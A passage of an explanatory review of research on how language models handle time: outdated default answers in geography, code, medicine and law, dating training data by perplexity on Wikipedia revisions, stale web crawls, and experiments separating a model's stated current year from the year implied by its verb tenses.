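The questions also used the old form of address, including a district that no longer exists, which may have led the models to answer from the same period. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names, without a district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of answers, so their earlier answers seem to have followed the wording. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49 percent, so the wording alone does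 not explain why these two models favored the old provinces.

Giving a model the current date often doesn't help. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time, although the service Phan and Nguyen used apparently supplied the date, since the model could state it. They also put the current date in the system prompt of 12 models with reasoning switched off, and ten still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the wards. A date had much more effect in the question itself. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may take a date in the system prompt as the current day rather than the period the question is about, which a date in the question makes explicit.

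An outdated answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has the current year wrong. GPT-5.5, for example, had the right date but still used a map from before July 2025.

The models also knew less about the reform below the provincial level. Even when the question mentioned the reorganization, Opus 5.5 named the correct new ward in only 65 percent of cases and GPT-6 in 40 percent. Haiku 5.5 and three other models that knew most of the new provinces did so in at most 4 percent. Giving a model the date can't correct those answers, because the model doesn't know the newer fact.

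Phan and Nguyen tested one reform in one language, and mostly ran each question only once. Their result shows that current models can still default to older facts, but not how common this is across subjects.

### Software, medicine and law

In programming, the newest answer can be wrong if the code has to run on an older version of a library. For example, code that calculates a certain Bessel function can call torch.special.i0 in recent versions of PyTorch, but with an older version it has to use scipy.special.i0. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of version-specific coding, describes an assistant that failed on this problem even though it could search the web.

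When a prompt doesn't specify a library version, models often choose an outdated function. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues of eight Python libraries, in which 25 to 38 percent of the relevant calls were to deprecated functions (those marked for removal). Specifying the version only partly solves the problem. The same paper reports that leading models succeed on 48 to 51 percent of tasks that specify one, and *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o solved 39.9 percent of 116 such problems when given ten attempts at each. A model that uses an old function by default may still know the new one, but a model that fails after being told the version probably can't tell the versions apart. These figures are for models older than today's.

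Whether a model favors old medical answers depends on the model. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) picked out 512 medical questions whose accepted answer had changed, from a set of about 16,500, and scored models against both the old and the latest answers. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the latest answers, the largest gap in that direction, and OLMo scored 2.9 points higher. The paper names only these two as favoring the latest answers, so the other models apparently did at least as well on the old ones. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), the questions named the year of a clinical guideline. Models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate on superseded guidelines as on current ones.

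The guideline test shows that older facts are not always stored better than newer ones. It doesn't show which edition a model uses by default, because its questions specified the edition. Current guidelines may appear in more places, while few pages still describe what an edition from ten years ago recommended. A list of football champions, by contrast, keeps every past winner.

The evidence on law is thinner. Phan and Nguyen cite VLegal-Bench, a set of tests on Vietnamese law in which models asked to pick the relevant article chose outdated legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025. They also cite evolveQA, which draws on updates from cloud-computing companies and the World Health Organization. Models in that test often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one without a list, much as GPT-5 could pick out share prices that it said it didn't know.

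Models also have trouble giving the date when a fact became true. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on up-to-date questions in several fields. On its Wikipedia questions, scores fell by an average of 21.7 percent when a correct answer also had to include the right date. A model asked how recent its answer is may therefore give a wrong date even when the answer is current.

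### Countries and languages

A model can also know little about a place, whatever the year. Asking about events well before the cutoff distinguishes this from outdated knowledge, as Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) did in *TiEBe*. They took notable events from 2015 to April 2025 from Wikipedia's year-by-year pages for 22 countries and the world as a whole, and wrote 17,370 English questions from the news articles and other sources those pages cite. An event's details don't change later, so a wrong answer means that the model lacks the fact, not that it is giving an outdated one.

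The nine models' average accuracy was fairly steady for 2015 to 2022, then fell for 2023 to 2025, when their training data ran out. Accuracy differed widely between countries throughout. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points.

Those gaps partly reflect the dates of the questions. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 78 percent of the questions concern 2023 or later, compared with 31 percent for the United States, so the models' training data was less likely to cover the Congolese events. When only events before 2023 were counted, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points. A later cutoff alone would therefore not close most of the large gaps. Some of these estimates rest on very few questions, such as the 31 English questions about the Congo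 before 2023.

In the same comparison, GPT-4.1 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o over the whole period but only 2 points more accurate on events before 2023, so its advantage came almost entirely from more recent knowledge.

The models were more accurate about countries with larger economies. The rank correlation between accuracy on events before 2023 and a country's total economic output was 0.73, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation with population was only 0.15. The likely reason is that countries with larger economies contribute more text to the training data.

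The language of the question usually mattered less than the country. Almeida and colleagues translated the questions for the 16 countries where English isn't the main language, and in ten of them average accuracy changed by less than 3 percent. It fell sharply for Amharic in Ethiopia and Tok Pisin in Papua New Guinea. The model answered more of the same questions correctly in English, so its weights held some facts that it couldn't use in the other language. Qwen2 72B also lost accuracy outside English, largely because it refused more often. A test given only in Tok Pisin would understate these models' knowledge of Papua New Guinea.

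Knowledge can be just as uneven between occupations. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 multiple-choice questions based on the published rules and guidance for 116 occupations. GPT-5.4 got 60.3 percent right overall but none of the questions for actuaries, sheet metal workers or fish and game wardens. With about four questions per occupation, a score of zero can be bad luck, but the leading models also got about 78 to 80 percent right for healthcare practitioners as a group and only 36 to 43 percent for office and administrative jobs. The questions don't cover changes over time, so these scores can't show whether the models' knowledge of office work is out of date or they never learned it.

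## Likelihood tests and audits of training data

RedPajama is an open language model whose training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. But when Cheng and colleagues measured how well it predicts successive versions of the same Wikipedia pages, it did best on those from mid-2019. They then searched the training data and found that over 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Similar old text may also explain why Llama 2's default answers best fit the facts of 2019.

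The model doesn't have to answer anything in this test, so refusals can't shift the result the way they may have in the news test by Pęzik and colleagues.

### Dating a model by the pages it predicts best

Perplexity condenses the probabilities that a model gives to the successive tokens of a text, p₁ to pₙ, into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text that resembles the training data has a lower perplexity. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) illustrates this with a series of models trained on text up to successive years. The perplexity of "COVID-19" is very high for the models whose training text ends before the pandemic and very low for the later ones.

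Cheng and colleagues took the 5,000 most edited pages on Wikipedia and downloaded each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023, for 85 versions of each page. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they discarded the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the scores, because a page occasionally turns into something else for a month, such as a redirect. They averaged the rest and rescaled each model's monthly averages from 0 at the lowest to 1 at the highest. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

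Rescaling makes it easier to compare models, but it hides how much each model's perplexity varies. A model whose perplexity ranges from 8.0 to 8.1 gets the same 0-to-1 curve as one that ranges from 8 to 12. Every curve also has a lowest month, even if it is almost flat for years on either side. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise treating the result as a spread of dates. In their checks, though, the lowest month did not change with model size for Pythia or LLaMA, or when they used 100 pages instead of 5,000.

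The lowest month is the date of the version that the model predicts best, which is not necessarily the last month it knows about. RedPajama's training data also included the 2023 versions, so the model may be able to recall facts from them.

### News articles as a check

Newspaper articles, unlike Wikipedia pages, usually don't change after publication, and new ones keep appearing. Cheng and colleagues therefore built another test set, with 500 New York Times articles for every month from January 2016 to July 2020, and measured perplexity on the first 256 tokens of each. In models whose last web crawl ended in early 2020, perplexity began to rise at that point, so the method's result for news matched the known end date of the web data.

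Newer models such as RedPajama couldn't be tested this way because the organization that supplies most open web data had stopped collecting the newspaper's articles. *DatedGPT* partly fills this gap with twelve small models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each model's perplexity on headlines about listed companies starts to rise around that model's cutoff.

News articles and Wikipedia pages give different results in likelihood tests. An article from May 2020 can't be in training data that ends in March 2020, and its events are new to the model however many older articles the data contains. Successive versions of a Wikipedia page, however, share most of their wording, and the version with the most copies in the training data tends to have the lowest perplexity. A model trained on news up to 2023 could therefore still have its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia pages from 2019.

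### Close matches and large gaps

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J are early open models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources. One source is a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which the Pile's creators deliberately included three times. All three have their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from about that month. The newer models in the study best fit versions much older than the ones their developers supplied.

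| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia copy supplied | Lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | 2020 | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | Early 2023 | None | About January 2020 |
| OLMo | 2023 | Early 2023 | Early 2020 |
| RedPajama | 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

Falcon-RW's developers excluded every page on wikipedia.org from its training data. The model still fits the Wikipedia of a particular period, because copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites stayed in the data.

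Cheng and colleagues compared only published and measured cutoff dates. They didn't ask any model for its cutoff, although Ai2 introduces the study with the example of a model that tells a user it was "trained up to March 2023".

### Old pages in new crawls

Most open training data starts with Common Crawl, an organization that crawls the web and publishes the pages in batches dated by when it visited them. *DatedGPT* points out that a page crawled in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. A crawl from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated since 2016, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

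Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens from several training sets. For each Wikipedia page, they searched a training set for the ten documents most similar to the page's opening. They compared each match with every monthly version of the page and counted how many characters they would have to change to turn one into the other. If the closest version differed by less than 20 percent of the document's length, they counted the document as a copy of that version.

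In RedPajama, more than four fifths of these copies were from before 2023. Perplexity was lowest around mid-2019, the period most of the copies from web crawls came from. The true share of old text could be higher, because the search queries used the wording of the most recent Wikipedia copy, which should favor recent versions. But ten matches per page is a small sample for a page that hundreds of sites have copied.

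Models trained on older crawls give older results, as this explanation predicts. LLaMA's training data draws on five crawls from 2017 to 2020 and RedPajama's on five from 2019 to 2023, and LLaMA's month of lowest perplexity is a few months earlier. OLMo, which used far more of the recent crawls than either, has a later one.

Developers still build training data from Common Crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) traces its use in open datasets from the Pile to the recent Nemotron-CC. *Olmo 3* lists 104 crawls from mid-2013 to late 2024 as the starting point for most of its pretraining text. Its developers filtered out about 85 percent of the documents, but the filters the paper describes remove text based on quality, language or web address, not age. The conditions that made RedPajama's Wikipedia text old therefore remain, though only a new audit could show how strong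 the effect is in Olmo 3.

News is an exception. Common Crawl runs a separate crawl of news sites, and *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion articles from it, finds that the number of articles crawled in a month is close to the number published that month. A developer could get text from a particular month much more reliably from this crawl than from the general one.

### Near-copies that deduplication misses

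Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training. If this worked perfectly, the many old copies of a Wikipedia page would shrink to one, and the recent copy would count for as much as any other. Cheng and colleagues found that it often fails, sometimes because of trivial differences:

- Two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty survived in Falcon-RW's data, although the passage they share differs only in its reference numbers. One cites note 147 where the other cites note 148.
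- The developers of C4, a dataset made from a single crawl in April 2019, removed repeated runs of three sentences. Two copies of the article on Natalie Portman remained that differ only in spacing.
- The article on Adam Sandler appears ten times in RedPajama's web data.

These failures do harm mainly because they leave more copies of old versions than of new ones. A version from 2018 has had years to spread to other sites, while the copy of Wikipedia that a developer adds on purpose normally contains each page once. If six outdated copies of a page survive beside one current copy, the model trains on the outdated wording six times as often.

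Pythia offers something close to an experiment on this, because its developers trained one set of models on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Deduplication removed the deliberate extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia but left many accidental duplicates, so older copies from the web had more influence on the second set of models. Those models therefore fit older text. They no longer have a sharp minimum in March 2020, and their lowest month is earlier.

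The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since deduplication changed the rest of the Pile as well. Reports of the result also conflict. Van Adrichem and colleagues list a March 2020 cutoff for three deduplicated Pythia models and credit it to Cheng and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues describe their deduplicated model as having an earlier cutoff. March 2020 matches the ordinary Pythia models, so the listed date may be a mix-up.

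The Pile shows that a developer can set the date of a model's knowledge by repeating recent text. This was easier with the Pile than it would be now, because web crawls made up a smaller share of it than of later datasets. A developer with trillions of tokens of crawled text would probably need more than the Pile's three copies.

### Why the last months before a cutoff are thin

People keep writing about any given month for years, so even a perfect crawl with no duplicates would probably contain relatively little text about its final months. This is an inference from how the web grows, and no published study appears to have measured it for web text.

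Suppose a country raises its retirement age from 65 to 66. On the day of the change, 1,000 web pages give the age as 65. Every month after that, 20 new pages give it as 66, and nobody corrects or deletes the old ones. The counts are invented, but they show how the mix of pages a model learns from depends on when its training data ends.

| Training data ends | Pages with 65 | Pages with 66 | Share with the new age |
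|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months after the change | 1,000 | 120 | 11% |
| 2 years after | 1,000 | 480 | 32% |
| 5 years after | 1,000 | 1,200 | 55% |

The outdated answer stays more common for just over four years. A model whose data ends six months after the change has seen 120 pages with the new age, which may well be enough to learn it. But it has seen the old age about eight times as often, so it might still give the old age by default.

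Better crawling can't fix this, because nobody has written the missing pages yet. A developer can only give the existing recent pages more weight or generate more text from them.

The nearest documented case concerns decades instead of months. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books written before 1840 and tested it on official annals compiled between 1914 and 1927. For each decade the annals describe, Liu compared how well this model and a modern one predicted the text, measured in bits per character (a close relative of perplexity). The gap between the two began to widen in the 1820s, about twenty years before the intended cutoff. The court chronicles that dominate the later training text stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's until 1856.

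The overlap between the annals and the training text shrinks in the same way. For events up to 1820, 17 percent of the six-character sequences in the annals also appear in the training text, compared with 13 percent for the 1820s and 10 percent for the 1830s.

Liu then trained two smaller models, one with the later court records and one without. The records and some other late books added only 2.7 percent to the training text. The two models performed almost identically on every decade up to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin. This is good evidence that missing later accounts caused the early decline. Web coverage of an event doesn't take 36 years to appear, so the case supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is on the web.

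There is a hint of the same pattern in English. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained only on historical text. The models began to assign lower probabilities to descriptions of events from shortly before their cutoffs. However, the results are averages for whole decades, which could make a sharp drop at the cutoff look as if it began earlier.

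Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2. The data runs to 2023, but the most common year in these phrases is 2008 in the main stage of pretraining and 2010 in the later one. A page written in 2022 can mention 2008, so the count can't separate old pages from new pages about old events. In either case, the training text contains less about 2022 than about years long before it.

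Coverage of recent months may also be thin because publishers have withdrawn their text. The number of articles in *Infini-News* drops noticeably from mid-2023, when many news publishers told Common Crawl's crawler not to collect their pages. The paper doesn't claim that one caused the other. If these restrictions did cause the drop, models that depend on Common Crawl would know less about events from late 2023 onward, even after other sites have had time to write about them. The restrictions could also have contributed to the decline that LLMLagBench found in scores for 2023, though that decline started earlier in the year.

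### Newer models, and earlier dates

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models, all with training data that ends in December 2023.

| Model | Lowest perplexity | Months before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 | 63 |
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 | 37 |

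Eight months of each gap come from the test, because its Wikipedia versions stop in April 2023 and it cannot return a later date. The rest of each gap is still larger than the gaps for most of the earlier models. OLMo 2 7B fits an older version of Wikipedia than the first OLMo did, despite its newer data.

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat these gaps as errors in estimating when the training data ends, and by that standard their own estimate from verb tense is much more accurate. But the Wikipedia test measures which version a model fits best, and that could correctly be the 2018 version if most of the copies in the training data are that old. Ai2 publishes OLMo 2's training data, so someone could settle the question by repeating the audit.

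The results for the two Llama 3.2 models are harder to trust. The models share a published cutoff, but their results in this test differ by 18 months. If their curves are nearly flat from 2019 to 2020, a tiny difference in perplexity could move the month with the lowest perplexity that far, and the rescaled curves wouldn't show how small the difference was.

Cheng and colleagues also tested three models whose developers don't publish the training data. Mistral and Llama 2 fit versions of Wikipedia from well before their cutoffs. Google's Gemma fit versions from roughly 2021, much later than the other two, which shows that a model's training text doesn't have to be as old as theirs. Google evidently did something different with its data, but nobody outside the company can tell what without access to it.

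Researchers have not run the perplexity test on the leading models of 2026. The test requires the probability the model assigns to every token in a text the tester supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide them. The evidence from perplexity therefore comes almost entirely from open models released between 2020 and 2024.

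### Familiar wording and usable facts

Perplexity can change for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned about a period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the vocabulary and grammar of web text shift from year to year, and that the estimated share of AI-written text has risen sharply. AI-written text may be easy for a model to predict even if the model was not trained on it. That would lower perplexity on recent pages and shift the month with the lowest perplexity later.

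This is unlikely to explain the original results. The page versions end in April 2023, before most of that rise. The same pages also gave different dates for the two models, March 2020 for Pythia and mid-2019 for RedPajama, while a quirk of the pages would have pushed both toward the same month. For newer text, dividing each model's score by a modern reference model's score, as Liu does, should remove much of the problem.

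Style causes a similar difficulty. Liu trained another small model without any books labeled as Qing dynasty (1644 to 1912). On events after 1840, its surprise was 17 percent higher than that of the model trained on text up to 1840, although neither model's training data covered those years. The difference arose because the model trained on text up to 1840 had learned the style of Qing officials. Liu also found that a model trained mainly on a collection from 1782 produced a curve with much the same shape as Lüshi-1840's, and concludes that the shape of a curve alone isn't enough to date a model.

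The facts a user cares about often make up very little of a page. Suppose an editor updates the name of a football club's manager, a single token in a 512-token passage. If the model assigns the old name a probability of 1/2 and the new one 1/100, the change raises the passage's perplexity by less than 1 percent. Rewording 60 tokens so that each becomes half as probable raises it by about 8 percent, even if every fact stays the same. The month with the lowest perplexity may therefore depend more on rewording than on changes in the facts.

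A model can also predict a description of an event well without being able to answer questions about the event. The model that Luo and colleagues trained on text up to 1913 had lower perplexity on descriptions of events from before its cutoff than on descriptions of later ones. But when they asked it about the earlier events, its best version gave the correct year and some correct detail for only 6.2 percent of them. Answering requires the model to produce the facts, whereas perplexity measures how well it predicts a description that already contains them.

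The same model also showed knowledge from after its cutoff when one of its answers drew on the 1964 Civil Rights Act, passed half a century later. Luo and colleagues traced this to later volumes of a long-running publication that the library had cataloged under the year the series began. A few such volumes contain too little text to noticeably change an average over hundreds of events, so a curve that rises at the right date doesn't prove that a model learned nothing from later text.

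## Experiments on the current year: asking for it and inferring it from verb tense

A model trained on text up to 2023 will normally write "In 2015 there were" but "In 2030 there will be". The year at which its verbs switch tense implies a current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this implied year with the one a model gives when asked directly. In the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, the two are at most a year apart. But when the team told a model that it was some other year, the model usually changed its answer while its verb tenses mostly stayed the same.

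### Two ways to measure the current year

The *associative current year* is the first year for which a model gives past-tense verbs less probability than present or future ones. To find it, the team gives the model the words "In [year] there" for each year in a range such as 1950 to 2050, and records the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. Present and future share a group because English often uses the same form for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". Together the five words account for over 90 percent of the probability, on average, in each of the 13 pretrained models the team compared.

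With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this.

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81% | 12% |
| 2022 | 66% | 26% |
| 2023 | 41% | 51% |
| 2024 | 22% | 70% |

This model's associative current year is 2023. The rule ignores everything after the first crossing, so the result would still be 2023 even if the model went back to the past tense for 2050.

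The *declarative current year* is the average of a model's answers to ten direct prompts, rounded to a whole year. Pretrained models, which only continue text, get openings such as "Today, the year is". Fine-tuned models get questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Some of the prompts are odd choices, such as "Write a story. Story: The year is", which invites a made-up year. The team had to work hard to find ten prompts that the OLMo 2 models would answer with a year.

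The switch in tense also appears with other openings, including "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and with a long list of verbs taken from dictionaries. The team also tried sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and the same sentence with "is". The probability of both versions rises toward the cutoff and then drops sharply. This pattern is weaker evidence, because a model would show it just from having seen recent years often and later years rarely.

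### How close the associative year is to the cutoff

Across the 13 pretrained models, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. Estimates from perplexity on old Wikipedia pages were off by 2.71 years on average. The associative year was too early for eight models, too late for one and correct for four. Early errors are to be expected because much of the text that mentions 2022 was written before 2022 and uses the future tense.

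The comparison is imperfect because the perplexity test by Cheng and colleagues estimates the date of a model's Wikipedia text, not the end of all its training data. RedPajama's result of mid-2019 counts here as a four-year error, although it may be the right date for the model's Wikipedia text.

For the five models trained on the Pile, the perplexity date matches their copy of Wikipedia exactly but still counts as an error of six months. The associative year is only slightly better for those models, with an average error of 4.8 months. Nearly all its advantage over the perplexity date comes from the eight newer models.

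Measuring in whole years also slightly lowers the associative year's error. If a model's data ends in September 2020 and its associative year is 2020, the error is zero. But rounding the perplexity dates the same way would only reduce their average error from 2.71 to about 2.4 years. Perplexity on news articles would be a fairer comparison, since it starts to rise close to the cutoff in the models researchers have tested.

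The team also tried a version of the prompt that includes a month. Its average error was 0.75 years. OLMo 2 7B accounts for more than half of the total error, because its verbs didn't switch tense until January 2029. Without that model, the average falls below five months. The monthly version is more precise for most models, but it can be far off, and a user who didn't already know the cutoff might not notice.

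### The tense comes from pretraining

Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, carefully selected mix. Ai2 publishes both datasets, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each year appears with each tense. One count covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other covered any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then applied the same first-crossing rule to these counts that they had applied to the models.

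| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The years from the models and the counts all move later from one stage to the next. Within each stage, the models' associative year stays roughly constant, and later fine-tuning barely changes it. This is good evidence that the models learn the switch from pretraining text.

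The match is less close in the first stage, where the looser count gives a year four or five years earlier than the models do. The team counted only a sample of the data, which may explain some of the difference. The models may also have learned more from the text than either count captures.

The second stage moved both models' associative year forward by two years, although it used much less text than the first. So the associative year can still change after most of a model's pretraining. A developer could probably update it with another round of pretraining on recent text, though the team didn't try this.

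### The stated year comes from fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, the OLMo 2 models answered inconsistently when asked what year it was. After the second stage of pretraining, the smaller model's average answer was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. The larger model's average was 2016. Neither average is close to 2023, when the training data ends, although the same models already switched verb tense at 2023 and 2024.

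After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, and the average probability they gave their answer rose from about 6 percent to between 50 and 60 percent. The most common year in the fine-tuning examples is also 2023. The later stages of post-training made little difference.

Fine-tuning could have had this effect by teaching the models to answer questions, which let them give a year they had already learned in pretraining, or by supplying the year in the examples. To distinguish between these explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned new copies of the 1B model on altered examples.

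For one copy, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the examples and no years. This copy answered 2021 to all nine prompts that produced a year, while a control copy trained on the full set answered 2023. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the answer consistent and much closer to the cutoff than before, but the years in the examples moved it from 2021 to 2023. The copy trained without years also gave its answer a lower average probability, 19 percent compared with the control's 47.5 percent.

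For eight other copies, the team kept all the examples but shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, which ranged from minus 35 to plus 200 depending on the copy. With 200 added, a conversation about 2023 became one about 2223. When asked for the year, seven of the eight copies gave the shifted year, and the other answered 2030 instead of 2029. The copy trained with 200 added answered 2223, even though its pretraining text ended in 2023.

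The team didn't ask these models for their knowledge cutoffs. But if ordinary mentions of years can move the declarative year by two centuries, it is more plausible that fine-tuning examples also determine self-reported cutoffs.

### Looking for the year inside the model

A language model processes each token through a series of layers and represents it at each layer as a long list of numbers. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the part of those numbers that determines the tense. They gave OLMo 2 7B two prompts, for example one with 1960 and one with 2050, and copied a small part of the representation of 2050 into the same place in the representation of 1960. If they had found the right part, the model should continue the sentence about 1960 with "will" or "is".

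A single direction in the representation of the year's last token controls the tense in layers 4 to 22. Swapping a random direction instead produced the expected tense in only 14 percent of cases, the same as the share of pairs where the tense wasn't supposed to change. The method also failed on a copy of the model with random weights, so the search procedure didn't create the effect by itself.

It is less clear what this direction represents. The team tried swapping in numbers from arithmetic problems, such as the 1953 in "16 * 1850 + 1953 is". In five of the early layers, the swap produced the expected tense more than 90 percent of the time, but in the last layers it almost never did. The direction therefore seems to represent the approximate size of a four-digit number in the early layers, whether or not the number is a year, and to become specific to dates only in later layers.

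The direction carries information about the year in the prompt, not the current year, and the rest of the network turns that information into a past or future verb. The team compares this to recalling a fact, with the year as the subject and its tense as the attribute. On that account, the current year is the point at which the recalled tense changes, and the model has no stored value of 2023 to compare with the year in each prompt.

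In a second set of experiments, the team switched off parts of the network, five layers at a time, to see which parts affected the output. For verb tense, the year tokens mattered most in the early layers and the final token mattered most in the later ones, which agrees with the results of the swaps. For the declarative year, the tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The most influential token was often the first one, even if it had nothing to do with time.

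The team concludes from this that the model produces the two years by different mechanisms. That may be right, but the evidence on the declarative side is weak. They appear to have run these tests on the pretrained model, adding worked examples to the prompts to get it to produce a year. At that stage the model's answers still varied from prompt to prompt, so the tests were unlikely to find a single consistent mechanism behind them. It would have been better to test the fine-tuned model, which always answers 2023. The stronger evidence for separate mechanisms is that the team could change either year without changing the other.

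### Attempts to change the year

The simplest way to update a model is to put the current year in its system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the prompt "The current year is [target year]" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used two fine-tuned copies of the 1B model. One had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was fine-tuned with a system prompt that always gave the year as 2023.

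| Fine-tuning | Declarative year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| With a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |

The second copy had seen only 2023 in its system prompt, yet it learned to repeat whatever year the prompt gave. Its average error was under half a year, compared with nearly seven years for the ordinary copy. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt, and matched the prompt's year in only five or six of 351 cases.

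The team then compared prompting with three changes to the weights. The first was the fine-tuning on shifted years described above. The other two were forms of weight editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model so that it responds differently to certain inputs. One edit taught the model a new answer to "The current year is", and the other taught it new verb tenses for many individual years, using phrases such as "In 2010 he". The table gives the associative year after each attempt.

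| Target | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Editing the stated year | Editing the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

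For all eight target years, editing the stated year made the model give the right year when asked, but the year inferred from its verb tenses stayed near its usual value. Editing the tenses brought the inferred year to within six years of every target, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked. No method in the study reliably changed both the stated and inferred years.

Fine-tuning on shifted years worked better than the team's summary suggests. The team correctly reports that the associative year matched the target in only one of eight copies, but shifting the examples forward by 18 and 35 years moved it to 2040 and 2050, close to the targets of 2041 and 2058. Shifting the examples backward had almost no effect. The copy with a target of 2017 came close, at 2020, but the other backward shifts also produced 2020.

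This asymmetry probably arises because the two sets of altered examples cover different years. When the years are shifted forward by 18, the examples include many past-tense sentences about years up to 2041, so the model learns to use the past tense for those years. The examples shifted back by 35 years almost never mention a year after 1988, so they don't contradict the huge number of past-tense sentences about 1990 to 2020 that the model saw in pretraining.

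### The effect of the prompt on later years

The match rates may also understate the effect of the prompt, because of how the team defined the associative year. They reported a second score that covers every year from 1900 to 2250. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct tense for each year. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always gives both tenses equal probability scores 0.69.

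Take the ordinary copy with 2223 in its prompt. Its associative year was 2023. Suppose the past tense had also been the less probable choice for every later year up to 2222. Each of those 200 years would then add more than 0.69 to the total, and the average over 351 years would have to be at least

200 × 0.69 / 351 ≈ 0.39.

But the reported score was 0.30, so the model must have preferred the past tense for at least 45 of those years, which is correct if the year is 2223. The associative year doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the first crossing.

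Some of this could have happened without the prompt, since a model has little text to teach it the right tense for a year like 2150. But changing only the stated year to 2223 gave a score of 0.73, so the prompt probably did push many of the later verbs toward the past. It did not move the switch around 2023, where pretraining provides plenty of evidence. A plot of tense against year for each prompt would show this much better than a single date.

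### Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5

The team repeated the prompting test on the larger OLMo 2 model and on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families.

| Model | Declarative year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
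| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

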